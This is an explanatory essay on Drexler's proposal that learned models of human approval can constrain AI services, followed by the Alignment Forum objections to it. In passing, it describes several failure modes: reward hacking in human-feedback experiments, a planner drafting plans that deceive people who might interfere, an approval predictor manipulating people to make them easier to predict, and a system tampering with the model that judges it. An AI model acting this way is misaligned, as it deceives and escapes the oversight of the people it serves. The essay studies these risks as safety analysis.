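# Drexler's claim that learned models of human approval can guide AI services

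## Comprehensive AI Services and the problem of specifying human values

Eric Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that machine learning can produce broad models that predict what people would approve and disapprove of, and that such models can help guide and constrain AI systems. If he is right, part of the alignment problem (getting AI systems to act as people want) can be addressed without first writing down human values in full.

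Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, wrote the report at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. It grew out of a series of Google Docs that he circulated between December 2016 and November 2018, so its forty sections overlap and the claim appears in several of them. He summarises the claim in section I.8, argues for it in section 22, and applies it in section 23, on human guidance of AI development, and section 26, on AI systems for engineering design. An approval model here is a learned model that predicts whether people would approve or disapprove of a described action or event.

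### Why a written statement of values looked out of reach

Drexler quotes an example that opens Nate Soares's paper on value learning. Someone gives a superintelligent system the task of curing cancer and, to be careful, asks for a process that removes cancerous cells from the body without harming the patient. That instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources, spreading robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, or kidnapping people to experiment on. An optimiser searches for whatever does best by the stated goal and gives no weight to anything the goal omits, so it would rate kidnapping highly if that sped up the trials.

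This is usually called perverse instantiation, which means meeting the letter of a goal in a way that its author would reject. Even a system with an excellent model of what its makers meant may choose its actions by what they wrote. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which announced Soares's paper, attributes the problem to the fit between human intentions and formal specification, which could be poor even for a superintelligent machine.

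One could forbid kidnapping, then theft, then the laboratories, but the list has no obvious end. The thorough remedy is to state human values completely and precisely enough for an AI system to optimise them safely, which is called value specification. Taylor et al. (2016) trace the term to Soares and Fallenstein, who in 2014 contrasted it with error tolerance, which means designing systems to avoid large side effects even when their objective is somewhat wrong.

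Even small tasks are hard to specify by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The designer has to express "clean" or "scrambled" as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly captures the idea will often reward behaviour nobody wanted. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought it unlikely that anyone could write a good specification of human values as a whole just by thinking hard, since even small errors can lead to bad results.

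There may be no complete and consistent account of human values to specify. A commenter on Shah's post pointed out that people with different life experiences end up with different values, so no set of observations seems able to yield such an account. Shah replied that anyone who takes this view has reason to doubt every scheme in which an AI system optimises a single true human utility function (a numerical score over outcomes), wherever the function comes from.

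### Services in place of one agent

The cancer example involves a single system that has one goal and can act on the whole world. Drexler questions this picture. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent is a single, general AI system that pursues its own long-term goals across all tasks. In the classic version, it also rewrites itself to become more capable. Drexler thinks that people could build such agents but have little need to. The AI that companies actually develop consists of services, such as systems that translate text, recognise faces or steer cars. An AI service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A growing collection of services can then have general intelligence, provided that it includes the service of making new ones. Drexler calls this Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). In a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler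 (2018) remarked that "comprehensive" in CAIS plays the same role as "general" in AGI.

In Drexler's account, AI services can be powerful, and some are agents in the ordinary sense. A self-driving car plans, heads for a destination and acts in the world. But its task ends when it arrives, and money or political influence would not make it better at that task. Drexler also argues that strong optimisation makes a service narrower, because off-task effort uses time and computation. A well-optimised component, he writes, will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". The argument holds only where the objective is bounded and penalises resource use and off-task effects. Drexler thinks these conditions are natural for services, but he also warns of enormous risks from autonomous corporations that apply the same broad knowledge to the unconstrained pursuit of profit.

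CAIS separates development from application. In a classic AGI agent, a single system learns, improves its own design and acts. In CAIS, developers with increasingly capable AI tools build and train a system, then release a version that can stay fixed while people use it. They collect experience from many copies, then test and release the next version. An online translator, for example, doesn't need the machinery for designing AI systems. The separation matters particularly for approval models because it lets developers test a model of human preferences by itself. The same test would be ambiguous if the model were inside an agent with its own goals, since the agent might have reasons to deceive the people running it.

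Under this approach, people would oversee the work of curing cancer rather than tell a machine to "cure cancer" and leave it unsupervised. Biomedical research consists of many jobs, from developing laboratory techniques and modelling biological systems to allocating money and treating patients. Drexler finds it hard to imagine developers treating them all as one task for one generic system to learn. Laws and institutional rules already require human oversight of much of this work, so he considers oversight part of the task rather than an obstacle to it.

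How much this helps depends on whether people keep using services instead of building AGI agents. Drexler admits that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that abundant AI services would make AGI agents easier to build. He argues that people would have little incentive to take that risk, because agents would offer little that services could not. Shah, among others, later disputed parts of this argument. Drexler also writes that, even when work is divided among services, the classic problems of value alignment return for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. He proposes models of human approval as a way to reduce some of these problems.

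### Translation without a definition of translation

Language translation is Drexler's standard example of a service that needs wide knowledge but stays within narrow bounds. A good translator has to know some chemistry to translate a chemistry textbook, and a great deal about human motives to translate novels. More knowledge of history, psychology or engineering would improve the translations further, with no natural stopping point short of superintelligence. Yet the system still only turns one string of characters into another, and each task ends when it produces the translation.

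Drexler's evidence came from the systems of the time. Google had trained its neural translation system on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and then found that a single model with 278 million parameters could handle twelve language pairs, with quality reasonably close to that of the best single-pair models. In Google's multilingual systems, sentences with the same meaning had similar internal representations, whatever their language. Drexler took this as a sign that the systems, which made no plans of their own, represented meaning in a form largely independent of any one language.

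In section 21.9, Drexler notes that no one formally specified what it means to translate a language when developing translation systems. The task was implicit in the training data, objective functions, resource limits and measures of efficiency. The training objective is a formula, but it scores agreement with human examples and doesn't define what makes a translation good. If developers can teach a skill as subtle as translation this way, perhaps they can also teach a system what people find acceptable without first defining it.

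Translation is an easy case, however. Human translators had already produced millions of usable examples, any reader of both languages can check the result, and a clumsy sentence does limited harm. A plan for a research programme may have no earlier examples to match, and its faults may show only after someone has carried it out. Drexler expects a wide range of tasks to follow the pattern of translation but says that how wide that range is remains an open question.

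A system that knows enough about the world to translate well would also have learned a good deal about what people object to. When Drexler presented his ideas at DeepMind, its co-founder Shane Legg observed that the classic disaster scenarios assume "superintelligence without common sense", a remark that Drexler repeated in his talk. But Soares's example shows that knowing what people object to prevents harm only if that knowledge affects which actions the system chooses. Drexler proposes putting the knowledge into a separate predictive model, which a planning system can consult.

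### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Others had hoped to get around the missing specification through value learning, in which an AI system infers human values from evidence. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguished two versions. In the ambitious version, as Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* presents it, the system learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough that it could keep pursuing them after the person died. In the narrow version, it learns the person's smaller, current aims, such as scheduling an appointment.

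Shah gives ambitious value learning a more technical definition, in which the system infers an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximises it. The inference is hard because the system is meant to do better than people would have done for themselves. A system that only imitates people can copy their errors, but one meant to surpass them has to distinguish choices that express what they care about from mistakes. This requires a model of human error, and a wrong model yields the wrong values. Narrow value learning aims only for good behaviour within some domain, with no guarantee about situations far outside it. Christiano thought that researchers had dismissed it too quickly. In his *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, he expected effective narrow learning to make the control problem significantly simpler, even for superintelligent systems.

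At Drexler's 2018 talk, a questioner asked whether someone must still specify human values in order to train an agent that shares them. Drexler answered that in a services model, one asks what a person wants done, and then how to avoid plans that "stupidly cause damage". He was not sure what value alignment meant in that setting, but thought it was much more narrow and particular.

Drexler's approval model still fits the distinction awkwardly. It would cover nearly everything people have opinions about, so its scope is as broad as that of ambitious value learning. But it predicts how people would judge described actions, without trying to recover the values behind those judgments. Drexler wants it to supply defaults and limits for bounded tasks, not a goal for a system to maximise across the whole future. In Soares and Fallenstein's terms, this puts it closer to error tolerance than to value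 specification.

### Two earlier proposals

Drexler connects approval models to two pieces of Christiano's work. The earlier, from 2014, is the approval-directed agent. Christiano imagined an agent, Arthur, with a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur has no separate goal for how the world should turn out. Because Arthur acts only on what looks good to Hugh, the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions. But Christiano expected errors to do less damage. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur acts half-heartedly, whereas an agent with a mistaken goal would pursue it in earnest and might hide that it was doing so.

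Arthur's behaviour depends heavily on how Hugh rates actions. Suppose Arthur puts the chance that a bridge will collapse at 1%, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, Arthur drives across, because crossing is very probably the best action and the ratings don't reflect how bad a collapse would be. Predicted approval therefore has to reflect how strongly Hugh disapproves, as well as whether he does. Christiano also saw that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he misunderstood them, and that an agent maximising his approval might find and take those actions.

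The later work is an experiment. Christiano and colleagues trained systems on tasks without giving them a score to aim for. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the clip that showed the better behaviour. From these choices the researchers trained what is now called a reward model, a model trained on human ratings whose scores then train another AI system. Write $\hat r$ for the reward the model assigns to an observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$ at step $t$, and $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two clips. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

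$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

If two clips have equal total reward, the predicted chance that the person prefers either one is 50%. If one clip's total is one unit higher, the predicted chance that the person prefers it is about 73%. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to make these predictions fit the person's choices as well as possible. Meanwhile, the agent trains to maximise the current $\hat r$. Its new behaviour supplies new clips, and the person's choices between them are used to correct $\hat r$ again.

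On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for agents to perform nearly as well as systems that had the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. Agents learned a good deal on most of them from 5,500 comparisons, but the method never got past the first level of Q\*bert with human feedback. The backflip result matters most for the specification problem, because it is unclear how anyone would write a reward function for a backflip by hand. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

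The experiment also produced a small perverse instantiation when the researchers collected all the feedback at the start of training. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and on Pong the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so volleys went on indefinitely. The researchers concluded that human feedback has to continue while the agent learns. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added human demonstrations in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their method beat an imitation baseline on seven of nine games, but they again reported cases of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits faults in the learned reward.

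Drexler cites the 2017 experiment in a footnote as evidence that a learned model of one observer's approval can teach a system difficult tasks. Each reward model in that experiment covered a single game or robot and learned only from people's comparisons for that task. Drexler has in mind a broader model, trained on what people have already written and filmed, that could give an initial estimate of whether people would approve of actions no overseer has yet rated.

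## How a model of human approval would be learned and used

Drexler never sets out his argument for approval models as a list. Put together, its steps run as follows:

1. Books, films, court records and other sources show how people respond to what others do.
2. Machine learning can generalise from these records to actions that appear in none of them.
3. A model that predicts approval need not be an agent with goals of its own.
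4. Other AI services can use its predictions as defaults, priors and constraints.
5. For a bounded task, this supplies much of what people wanted from a value specification.

Drexler's argument is mostly about what future systems could do. He reports no experiment of his own and proposes no particular training method. His claim that machine learning could produce broad models of approval refers to superintelligent-level machine learning, though he also wants researchers to consider what they could build with the methods available when he was writing.

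### Learning from what people have written

Drexler starts from a remark he attributes to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell says AI systems will learn patterns of approval by reading as well as by watching, because almost everything ever written is about "people doing things, and other people having opinions about it". Drexler gives no source for the quotation. Elsewhere in the report he traces the idea to a 2015 Quanta Magazine interview, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*. Russell makes the same point there, but in different words. He says that books, films and the web hold an enormous amount of information about human actions and people's attitudes to those actions, including "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why".

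Russell had the more ambitious hope that machines could use the evidence to acquire an approximation of human values, partly through inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring from people's behaviour what score they are trying to maximise. His example is a household robot that watches its owner get out of bed, grind coffee beans, steam milk and then seem happy. The robot should learn that the owner values coffee in the morning. Drexler's model would draw on the same kind of evidence, but it would only have to predict that the owner would be pleased to find coffee ready at seven and annoyed to hear the grinder at four, whatever values lie behind those reactions.

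Drexler's list of sources includes news, tweets, history, fiction, advice columns, sitcoms, CCTV footage, legal codes, court records and moral philosophy. He writes that existing text and video together reflect millions of person-years of real and imagined actions, events and responses. These sources would teach a model different things. A court record pairs an act with a verdict and the reasons for it, and an advice column often explains which circumstances would have changed the answer. CCTV footage shows how people behave but rarely what others think of it. Fiction covers acts that nobody has yet carried out, but a learner has to work out whether the author agrees with the narrator. The law is also an imperfect guide to approval, since it permits many things that people disapprove of.

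The written record also overrepresents some events and people. People write about thefts but seldom about the absence of theft, so a model would have to learn that people usually accept what they don't write about. People who write a lot would count for more than people who write nothing. Drexler doesn't discuss these biases. They make the quantity of text weak evidence of how well a model would represent everyone's views, though they don't make prediction impossible.

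For cases that the record leaves out, Drexler suggests an online system that challenges people to "fool the AI" by inventing situations in which it mispredicts human approval. A participant would describe a difficult case, the model would make its prediction, and if people's actual judgment differed, the case would become a new training example. Developers would learn where the model's competence ends, and the model would get practice on imaginative hypotheticals. This seems a good way to find mistakes in cases that people can think of. But a powerful planning system might come up with stranger plans than any participant did, and the challenge offers less reassurance about those.

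### Predicting without pursuing goals

An approval model, like a translation system, finishes its task when it gives an answer. Drexler writes that developing such models need not bring the risks associated with agents, which leaves open that a badly built one could.

In Drexler's account of AI development, machine learning can improve a great deal without anyone building an advanced agent, because agents are possible products of the process and not tools it requires. Developers could therefore have good approval models before they build the systems that most need guidance. Keeping development separate from use adds some protection. A planning system that could alter the model judging its plans might end up with one that approves whatever it proposes, and using a fixed release of the model prevents this.

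An accurate model of human approval does not make the systems that consult it safe. Drexler expects some of those systems to be agents, and an agent can ignore the model's predictions. The model's lack of goals also doesn't settle whether its predictions could manipulate the people who rely on them. Critics on the Alignment Forum later raised this concern.

### Approval of an event and the chance of the event

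Whether people would approve of a plan depends on what would happen if someone carried it out and on what people would think of that. Drexler's model covers only people's reactions. He points out twice that predicting approval given an event is different from predicting the event. He gives no formula, but one way to write the distinction, in notation that is not his, is

$$P(\text{approve} \mid \text{plan}) = \sum_e P(e \mid \text{plan}) \times P(\text{approve} \mid e)$$

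Here $e$ ranges over the ways things could go. The description of each $e$ has to include the means as well as the result, since otherwise a cure that depended on kidnapping would look like any other cure. A model of the world, such as an engineering simulation, gives the first factor, $P(e \mid \text{plan})$, and the approval model gives the second, $P(\text{approve} \mid e)$.

Suppose a city wants fewer mosquito bites and asks a planning service for proposals. One proposal is to spray a new insecticide. There is a 95% chance that bites fall sharply and nothing else happens, and the approval model gives a resident a 0.9 chance of approving of that outcome. There is a 5% chance that the insecticide gets into the drinking water and poisons people, which a resident would approve of with probability 0.02. The plan's predicted approval is

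$$0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.856$$

If the planning service had not foreseen the contamination, it would have put all the probability on the good outcome, and the average approval would have been 0.90. A one-in-twenty chance of mass poisoning lowers that score by less than 0.05. Suppose the alternative is to drain standing water, which works slightly less well, carries no serious risk and has a predicted approval of 0.85. A service that ranked plans by average approval would choose the insecticide.

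The average barely moves because a probability of approval can't go below zero, however terrible the event. Christiano's agent Arthur drove across the doubtful bridge for much the same reason. A useful constraint therefore has to apply to the worst events the service foresees. The city might exclude any plan with more than a 1% chance of an event whose predicted approval is below 0.1, which would rule out the insecticide but not the drainage.

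Drexler writes that models of disapproval could help development systems suggest or implement both hard and soft constraints, but he doesn't say how to set them. The rule above is a hard constraint, because no other advantage can make up for breaking it. A soft constraint might instead subtract twice the probability of such an event from the plan's score. The insecticide plan would then score 0.756, below the drainage plan but above a harmless plan with a predicted approval of 0.7. Both kinds of constraint also need some measure of severity, to distinguish poisoned water from something like a new city logo, which residents might dislike almost as unanimously.

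None of these rules will stop a disaster that the planning service doesn't predict. The approval model would have judged the poisoned water correctly, but the service never submits that outcome to it. Drexler accepts this limit, writing that approval models may fail to reflect unpredictable, unintended consequences and still be effective in assessing consequences that a system predicts and intends.

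Intended consequences matter a lot for perverse instantiation. Suppose the service proposes to stop the bites by forcing everyone in the district to move away. It predicts, correctly and with near certainty, that the bites will stop and the residents will lose their homes. If the approval model gives that outcome 0.03, the whole plan scores about 0.03, and the city can reject it without discovering any hidden side effect. The kidnappings in Soares's cancer example would likewise be part of the plan, because an optimiser would choose them on purpose.

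They would also have to be part of the description, because an approval model on its own can predict approval only from the information it is given. If the service reported only that bites had fallen to zero after a successful relocation programme, the predicted approval might be quite high. Drexler's partial answer is to use other AI systems as critics, which would examine a proposal's scope and effects and report risks and perverse consequences to users and regulators.

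### Defaults, priors and constraints

Drexler describes one setting, engineering design, in enough detail to show where the predictions would be used. A client explains what they want in ordinary language, perhaps with sketches. The system turns this into a concept and then into technical specifications, going back to the client as the objectives become clearer. It generates candidate designs, simulates them, and scores them against objectives and constraints, some of them unstated. Designs that pass are then screened and compared with rivals before anyone builds them.

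An approval model would be most useful for unstated requirements. Suppose a council asks for a footbridge and mentions only the river and the budget. A model of approval would lead the system to include handrails and lighting by default. A model of what concerns people might prompt it to ask about the houses the bridge would overlook. A model of disapproval could lead it to reject a design that is cheap because it blocks an ambulance lane. The council could still overrule the defaults. For example, the system could omit the lighting if the council explained that the bridge was a film set due to come down the next day.

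Drexler often calls these predictions priors, which are starting expectations that specific evidence or instructions then revise. Priors would also help systems that learn by observation. From what Russell's robot saw in the kitchen, it could infer that the owner enjoys the noise or likes the steam. A robot that already had a broad model of human preferences would start with the hypothesis that the owner wanted coffee, and would need less observation to confirm it. Drexler suggests that the same kind of prior could help approval-directed agents interpret an overseer's approval of particular actions and extend it to unfamiliar domains.

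Another use draws on Stuart Armstrong's concept of low-impact AI, meaning systems that avoid significant unintended effects while doing their task. "Significant" is hard to define. A robot that fetches a cup of tea stirs the air, warms the room slightly and moves many dust particles, and nobody minds. If it treads on the cat's tail, the physical change is small, but the owner minds very much. These effects would be hard to rank sensibly by measuring physical change. Drexler observes that a model of what people approve of implies a model of what they regard as significant, so a system could use it to decide which side effects to minimise.

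Predicting that people will care about something is often easier than predicting what they will decide, so Drexler thinks an imperfect model of approval should contain a more reliable model of concern. When the system predicts concern but cannot confidently predict approval, it should ask a person for advice.

A service that manages samples in a medical laboratory, for example, can rearrange the freezer without asking, because nobody is likely to care. It can also be confident, without asking, that it should not destroy the only sample from a patient who is still in treatment. But it should ask before using leftover samples in a new study, because people clearly care about consent, and whether they would approve depends on what the patients agreed to and how easily they could be identified. If many copies of the service learn from the answer, each question makes several later ones unnecessary,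 and people can concentrate on the cases that need them.

This is probably the most practical part of the proposal, because it gives the model a useful way to act when it is uncertain. It still depends on the model detecting that there is something to ask about. Drexler offers no evidence that concern is easier to predict. That seems likely for familiar subjects such as consent, but less likely for new kinds of harm that people haven't yet learned to worry about. In those cases, the model might predict no concern, and the service would proceed without asking.

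### Biomedical research without a definition of welfare

Drexler's strongest claim is that, for bounded tasks, learned models of human approval could provide much of the guidance that a value specification would. He tests this on Soares's example of curing cancer, describing in section 28 how AI services could make human oversight of the research more effective without anyone defining human welfare.

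Some services would describe research proposals by their likely consequences for people. A funding body or a regulator could then judge a programme whose technical details were too complex to follow. Models of human concern would direct scarce attention to the parts of a proposal that people would want to examine. Research funders would compare projects by their technical merits and by their costs and benefits to people. Patients and physicians would make clinical decisions with far better advice than they have now.

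In each case, someone makes a particular judgment when it is needed. A patient may have to choose between two years with severe side effects and one year in fairly good health. That is a hard choice about welfare, but neither the patient nor the system explaining the options needs a general theory of welfare. Drexler thinks the lesson from translation, where developers taught a task without formally specifying it, may generalise quite widely across biomedical work.

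Narrow tasks and existing institutions seem to provide most of the safety in this arrangement. A service that only analyses tissue samples cannot kidnap anyone, regulators can refuse permission for a trial, and patients can refuse to take part. An approval model would matter mainly for choices that no rule covers and that are too numerous for people to check. The claim is plausible for the whole arrangement, but it would be much less plausible for an approval model attached to a single agent with the goal of curing cancer, which Drexler doesn't recommend.

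Russell had a similar hope for machines that learn human values. He told Quanta Magazine that if a machine had the basics right, one should be able to show that it could not be very harmful, even if it missed some details. But he also asked whether more intelligent systems would need better and better value functions to handle the remaining details, and said he didn't know. Drexler's approach avoids some of the difficulty by limiting what each system does. It doesn't specify how good an approval model has to be for a given task, and he expects this to vary by task.

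### Disagreement and tasks with broad effects

The examples so far have mostly treated people as if they agreed. Drexler writes that models for broad application must account for the diversity of human preferences, and he wants them to predict disagreement as well as approval. A single number is not enough, because a predicted approval of 0.5 might mean that the public is evenly split or that the model has too little information to predict what people think. Asking a person helps if the model lacks information, but if the public is split, the answer may only reveal which side that person is on.

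Drexler says the models must also account for people's opinions about each other's preferences. A vegetarian may disapprove of a neighbour eating steak but disapprove far more of a machine that took the steak away. A system that blocked every act with low predicted approval would impose the majority's tastes on everyone else. To avoid this, the model would have to predict what people think of interference, including interference with things they dislike. Drexler raises the issue but doesn't propose a rule for weighing one group's approval against another's.

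In the interview, Russell suggested that machines might err on the side of doing nothing where values conflict, though he thought this could be difficult. A household robot would face many trade-offs, and it would need to share a good cross-section of human values to make them. A robot that lacked some obvious value might cook the cat because the fridge was empty and the children were hungry. He expected the market to help, since one or two such incidents would put people off buying the robots. That incentive works best when the harm is obvious and the buyer suffers it. Drexler points to cases where competition works against people's interests, such as news that spreads regardless of its truth and food that stimulates appetite regardless of health. He warns that even systems that give people what they think they want can have bad results.

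Drexler expects the difficulty of modelling human approval to vary enormously between tasks. Criteria for approval may be fairly straightforward for self-driving cars, because nearly everyone wants the car to reach its destination without hitting anybody. He writes that the criteria may be "intractable" for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. Redesigning a country's pension system, for instance, would set the interests of workers against those of pensioners and affect people too young to have an opinion. Drexler thinks approval models could still substantially mitigate perverse instantiation in such tasks, because they would identify many plans that almost everyone would reject. They would not determine which of the remaining plans is best. He claims only that approval models can help with alignment, and he advises developers to avoid the general problems of value alignment until someone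 has solved them.

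## Objections on the Alignment Forum: values, manipulation and merged systems

Discussion of CAIS on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers post and comment, centred on Rohin Shah's January 2019 summary of Drexler's report. Shah mentioned approval models once in it. He thought safety researchers should work out and write down the best development practices, such as using predictions of human approval and disapproval as a "sanity check" on any plan that is put into action.

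A model of human approval used as a sanity check has a modest role, since it catches plans that are plainly wrong and leaves the choice among the rest to someone else. Donald Hobson doubted that services would stay within their bounds, because there are many ways to break out of a restriction and nobody knows how to recognise them all in advance. Shah replied that CAIS would definitely use information about human preferences, and pointed to section 22 of Drexler's report. But Shah read the report mainly as a prediction of how people will reach superintelligence, and not really as an approach to safety.

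In section 4, Drexler presents the services model as both a description and a recommendation. Developers already build bounded services, which happens to help with safety, so he recommends that they keep doing it deliberately. The recommendation matters more for approval models, because AI could arrive as a collection of services without anyone checking the services' plans against a model of human approval. But elsewhere in the same discussion Shah, defending Drexler's model, said that safety in a CAIS world already depends partly on services that make sure people would approve of objectives.

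### What people approve of and what they value

People sometimes approve of things because they are in a hurry or because nobody has told them about the drawbacks. A model that accurately predicts their approval will also predict these mistaken approvals.

Around the same time, Shah was publishing a sequence of posts on value learning, which included an essay by Christiano on why better prediction of people's behavior doesn't solve the problem of working out what they want. Christiano imagined having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations, then trying to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. He called this the easy version of the problem, since real systems have far less information and computing power, and thought it was still far from solved.

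The table doesn't mark which choices were mistakes. If someone buys a lottery ticket every week, they may enjoy the hope of winning or they may misjudge the odds, and both explanations can fit everything they do. Ambitious value learning needs a model of human error, and predicting choices accurately doesn't show which model is right. Existing methods mostly assumed that people choose rationally, with some random noise. Christiano thought this was good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

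Christiano was writing about goals inferred from behaviour, but his argument extends to approval. Suppose 80% of a town's residents approve of building houses on a wetland when surveyed on the street, but only 35% approve after an hour with a flood engineer. A model trained on the street surveys should predict 80% approval. Training it on more street surveys will bring its prediction closer to 80%, not to 35%.

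The developers could train it on the second kind of judgment instead. Christiano's approval-directed agent works this way in principle, since it predicts how its overseer would rate an action after considering it at length. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI safety, pointed out that someone still has to specify what "considering it at length" means, or get a system to learn it. The system also needs a model of the person as they are now, as a starting point for the reflection. Dai therefore wasn't convinced that approval-directed agents were much more robust than the alternatives, though he leaned towards Christiano's approach overall.

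The reply to Dai was that a predictor could learn from examples of approval after reflection, in the ordinary way, without any definition of reflection. This works where developers can collect such examples. They still have to choose the conditions for reflection, and people who spend an hour with a flood engineer may judge differently from people who spend it with a family that needs a house. That choice matters a great deal for judgments about the wetland, but often matters little for a sanity check, because hardly anyone would approve of kidnapping patients under any of these conditions.

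### Learning what not to do

Shah's sequence offers some support for aiming at the easier cases. He suggested dividing value learning into learning what to do and learning what not to do. He argued that ordinary AI research would keep making progress on the first, and that catastrophe happens when a capable system lacks the second. People handle the second with norms. A contract with a cleaner doesn't mention vases, but both sides understand that the cleaner shouldn't smash them on purpose. Children pick up such rules fairly reliably, whereas adults struggle to say what their values are. Shah concluded that norms are probably easier to learn than the full set of human values, though he didn't claim that learning them is easier than every other approach to alignment.

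Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, listed CAIS and norm-following AI as possible ways to avoid building a system that pursues long-term goals. He thought both could lead to a good future in a similar way, with people in charge and AI systems helping them make better decisions. Shah's comparison can be extended to models of disapproval, which do roughly the same job as a learned set of norms because both mainly rule plans out. But norms belong to groups, and a model that averaged individual opinions might miss norms that hold even where individuals have no preference, such as which side of the road to drive on.

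A well-known weakness of prohibitions is that a capable system with a goal may look for the nearest plan that no rule forbids. If a planner can't take patients by force, it might pay their relatives to pressure them. When a commenter asked how much this worried him, Shah said it was too early to tell. He thought such workarounds were very likely if the norms were fixed, but that things might be fine if the norms changed as fast as the world did. Drexler's approval model has an advantage over a fixed list because it can generalise from force to pressure. But it generalises from what people thought at the time of training, so a stable release will gradually go out of date.

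### New technologies and late safety services

Dai thought Drexler's report had too little about how AI could make people's judgment less reliable. He counted three short paragraphs on such problems, and worried that AI would by default put people into new circumstances faster than they could adapt. Shah was more hopeful, and suggested in the comments on the report that developers could build services to assess how disruptive a new technology would be, whether a plan closes off future options, and what blind spots people have.

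Dai asked how anyone would build them. There is little training data on how new technologies disrupt societies, and past technologies may be a poor guide to the next one. A narrow system could easily miss what was new about a situation. A general-purpose reasoner might notice it, but by the time one existed, AI would already have produced many of the dangerous technologies, and the reasoner could have replaced many of the separate services. Dai also did not see how people would know whether to trust its answers.

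Shah admitted that he couldn't really say how to implement such services. His confidence came from the general trend of AI systems taking on increasingly complex tasks, and he agreed with the rest of what Dai had said. He then compared CAIS to iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal for a system that answers hard questions by splitting them into easier ones. At any given time, people could build services only one or two steps more advanced than those they already had. Dai found this sensible but thought it strengthened the worry, and Shah didn't dispute Dai's reasoning. The services most needed for safety might be many steps away, or not reachable by such steps at all, while the simpler services that dangerous projects need would already be widely available.

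Part of Dai's objection concerns forecasting events, which an approval model doesn't attempt, but the objection also applies to predicting approval. A model could learn early on that people object to theft, because the record contains many thefts. It would have much less evidence about how people would judge a drug that lets employers make their staff content with any job. People have not yet formed settled opinions about such a drug, and some of their eventual opinions may depend on whether they have taken it. *Human AI complementarity*, a later post about oversight, similarly says AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without consulting them.

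Drexler's rule that a system should ask when it expects concern and can't predict approval is a reasonable way to handle missing data, but it works less well when people's judgment has already changed for the worse. In the comments on *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Dai suggested that real people might be corrupted before it became feasible to defer to idealised versions of them. He could see only one remedy, an AI system whose final goal was to defer to the idealised people. Shah granted that such a system could solve the problem, and that it wasn't clear whether AI without goals of its own could do something similar.

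### Would the predictor manipulate people?

The most specific argument about approval models came out of a disagreement over planning services. Dai asked why someone couldn't build an AGI agent by connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out. Shah first answered that two bounded services wouldn't acquire dangerous subgoals when combined. Dai replied that a planner asked to cure cancer, however bounded, could still write a plan that involved deceiving anyone who might interfere. Shah conceded that the dangerous subgoals would then be in the plan instead of in the service. He still thought this was an improvement, because people could read the plan before it was carried out, or use an approval model to check that the system had the right goal.

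Shah argued that a model of approval able to supervise an AGI agent, as Drexler conceives it, would have to be another AGI agent. That second agent would pursue a goal such as predicting approval as accurately as possible, and it could do so by manipulating people to make their approval easier to predict. He wrote that this problem wouldn't arise in CAIS because the approval model isn't searching over possibilities that involve manipulating people.

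A small calculation shows why accuracy could reward manipulation. If a fraction $p$ of people approve of something and the model can't tell in advance who they are, its best prediction for each person is $p$. Counting approval as 1 and disapproval as 0, the expected squared error is

$$p(1-p)$$

If people are evenly split, the error is 0.25. If 90% of them approve, it falls to 0.09. A system that could persuade people to make that shift would therefore cut its error by almost two thirds without learning anything more about them.

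A model undergoing ordinary training on past records can't alter the judgments it predicts, because they are already in the data. It can reduce its error only by predicting better. This is a good reason to accept Shah's argument as it applies to a model trained once on a fixed collection of text, but it depends on training producing a plain predictor. Shah worried about inner optimisers, systems that arise during training and carry out searches of their own, and said he didn't know what Drexler thought of them.

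Retraining is harder to deal with. Drexler's proposal to separate development from application guards against "perverse feedback loops involving self-modification", but the public's reactions can also create a feedback loop. Developers release a model, a planning service uses it to choose which proposals people see, people get used to those proposals, and the developers train the next release on their reactions. If the first release slightly underestimated support for open-air markets, the service might propose few of them. After ten years, residents might have little experience of markets and little enthusiasm for them, and the next release would accurately predict low support.

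Nobody in that story is trying to manipulate anyone, and the model isn't searching for anything, but the developers might be searching for it. Suppose they test two candidate releases in different cities and keep the more accurate one. One release publishes its predictions, and residents who hear that most people like a proposal become more inclined to like it. That release will seem more accurate, so the developers will select it for an influence over people that they never wanted it to have.

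Developers could reduce the feedback loop between the model's predictions and people's judgments by testing each release on people who haven't seen its predictions, and by keeping older judgments for comparison. Both measures are hard to reconcile with Drexler's expectation that much of the improvement in AI services will come from pooling experience across large deployments, because earlier releases have affected that data. Refusing to retrain would stop the loop, but the model would then fall behind when people change their views for good reasons of their own. Shah's argument therefore seems right about the model but doesn't fully account for the process that produces it.

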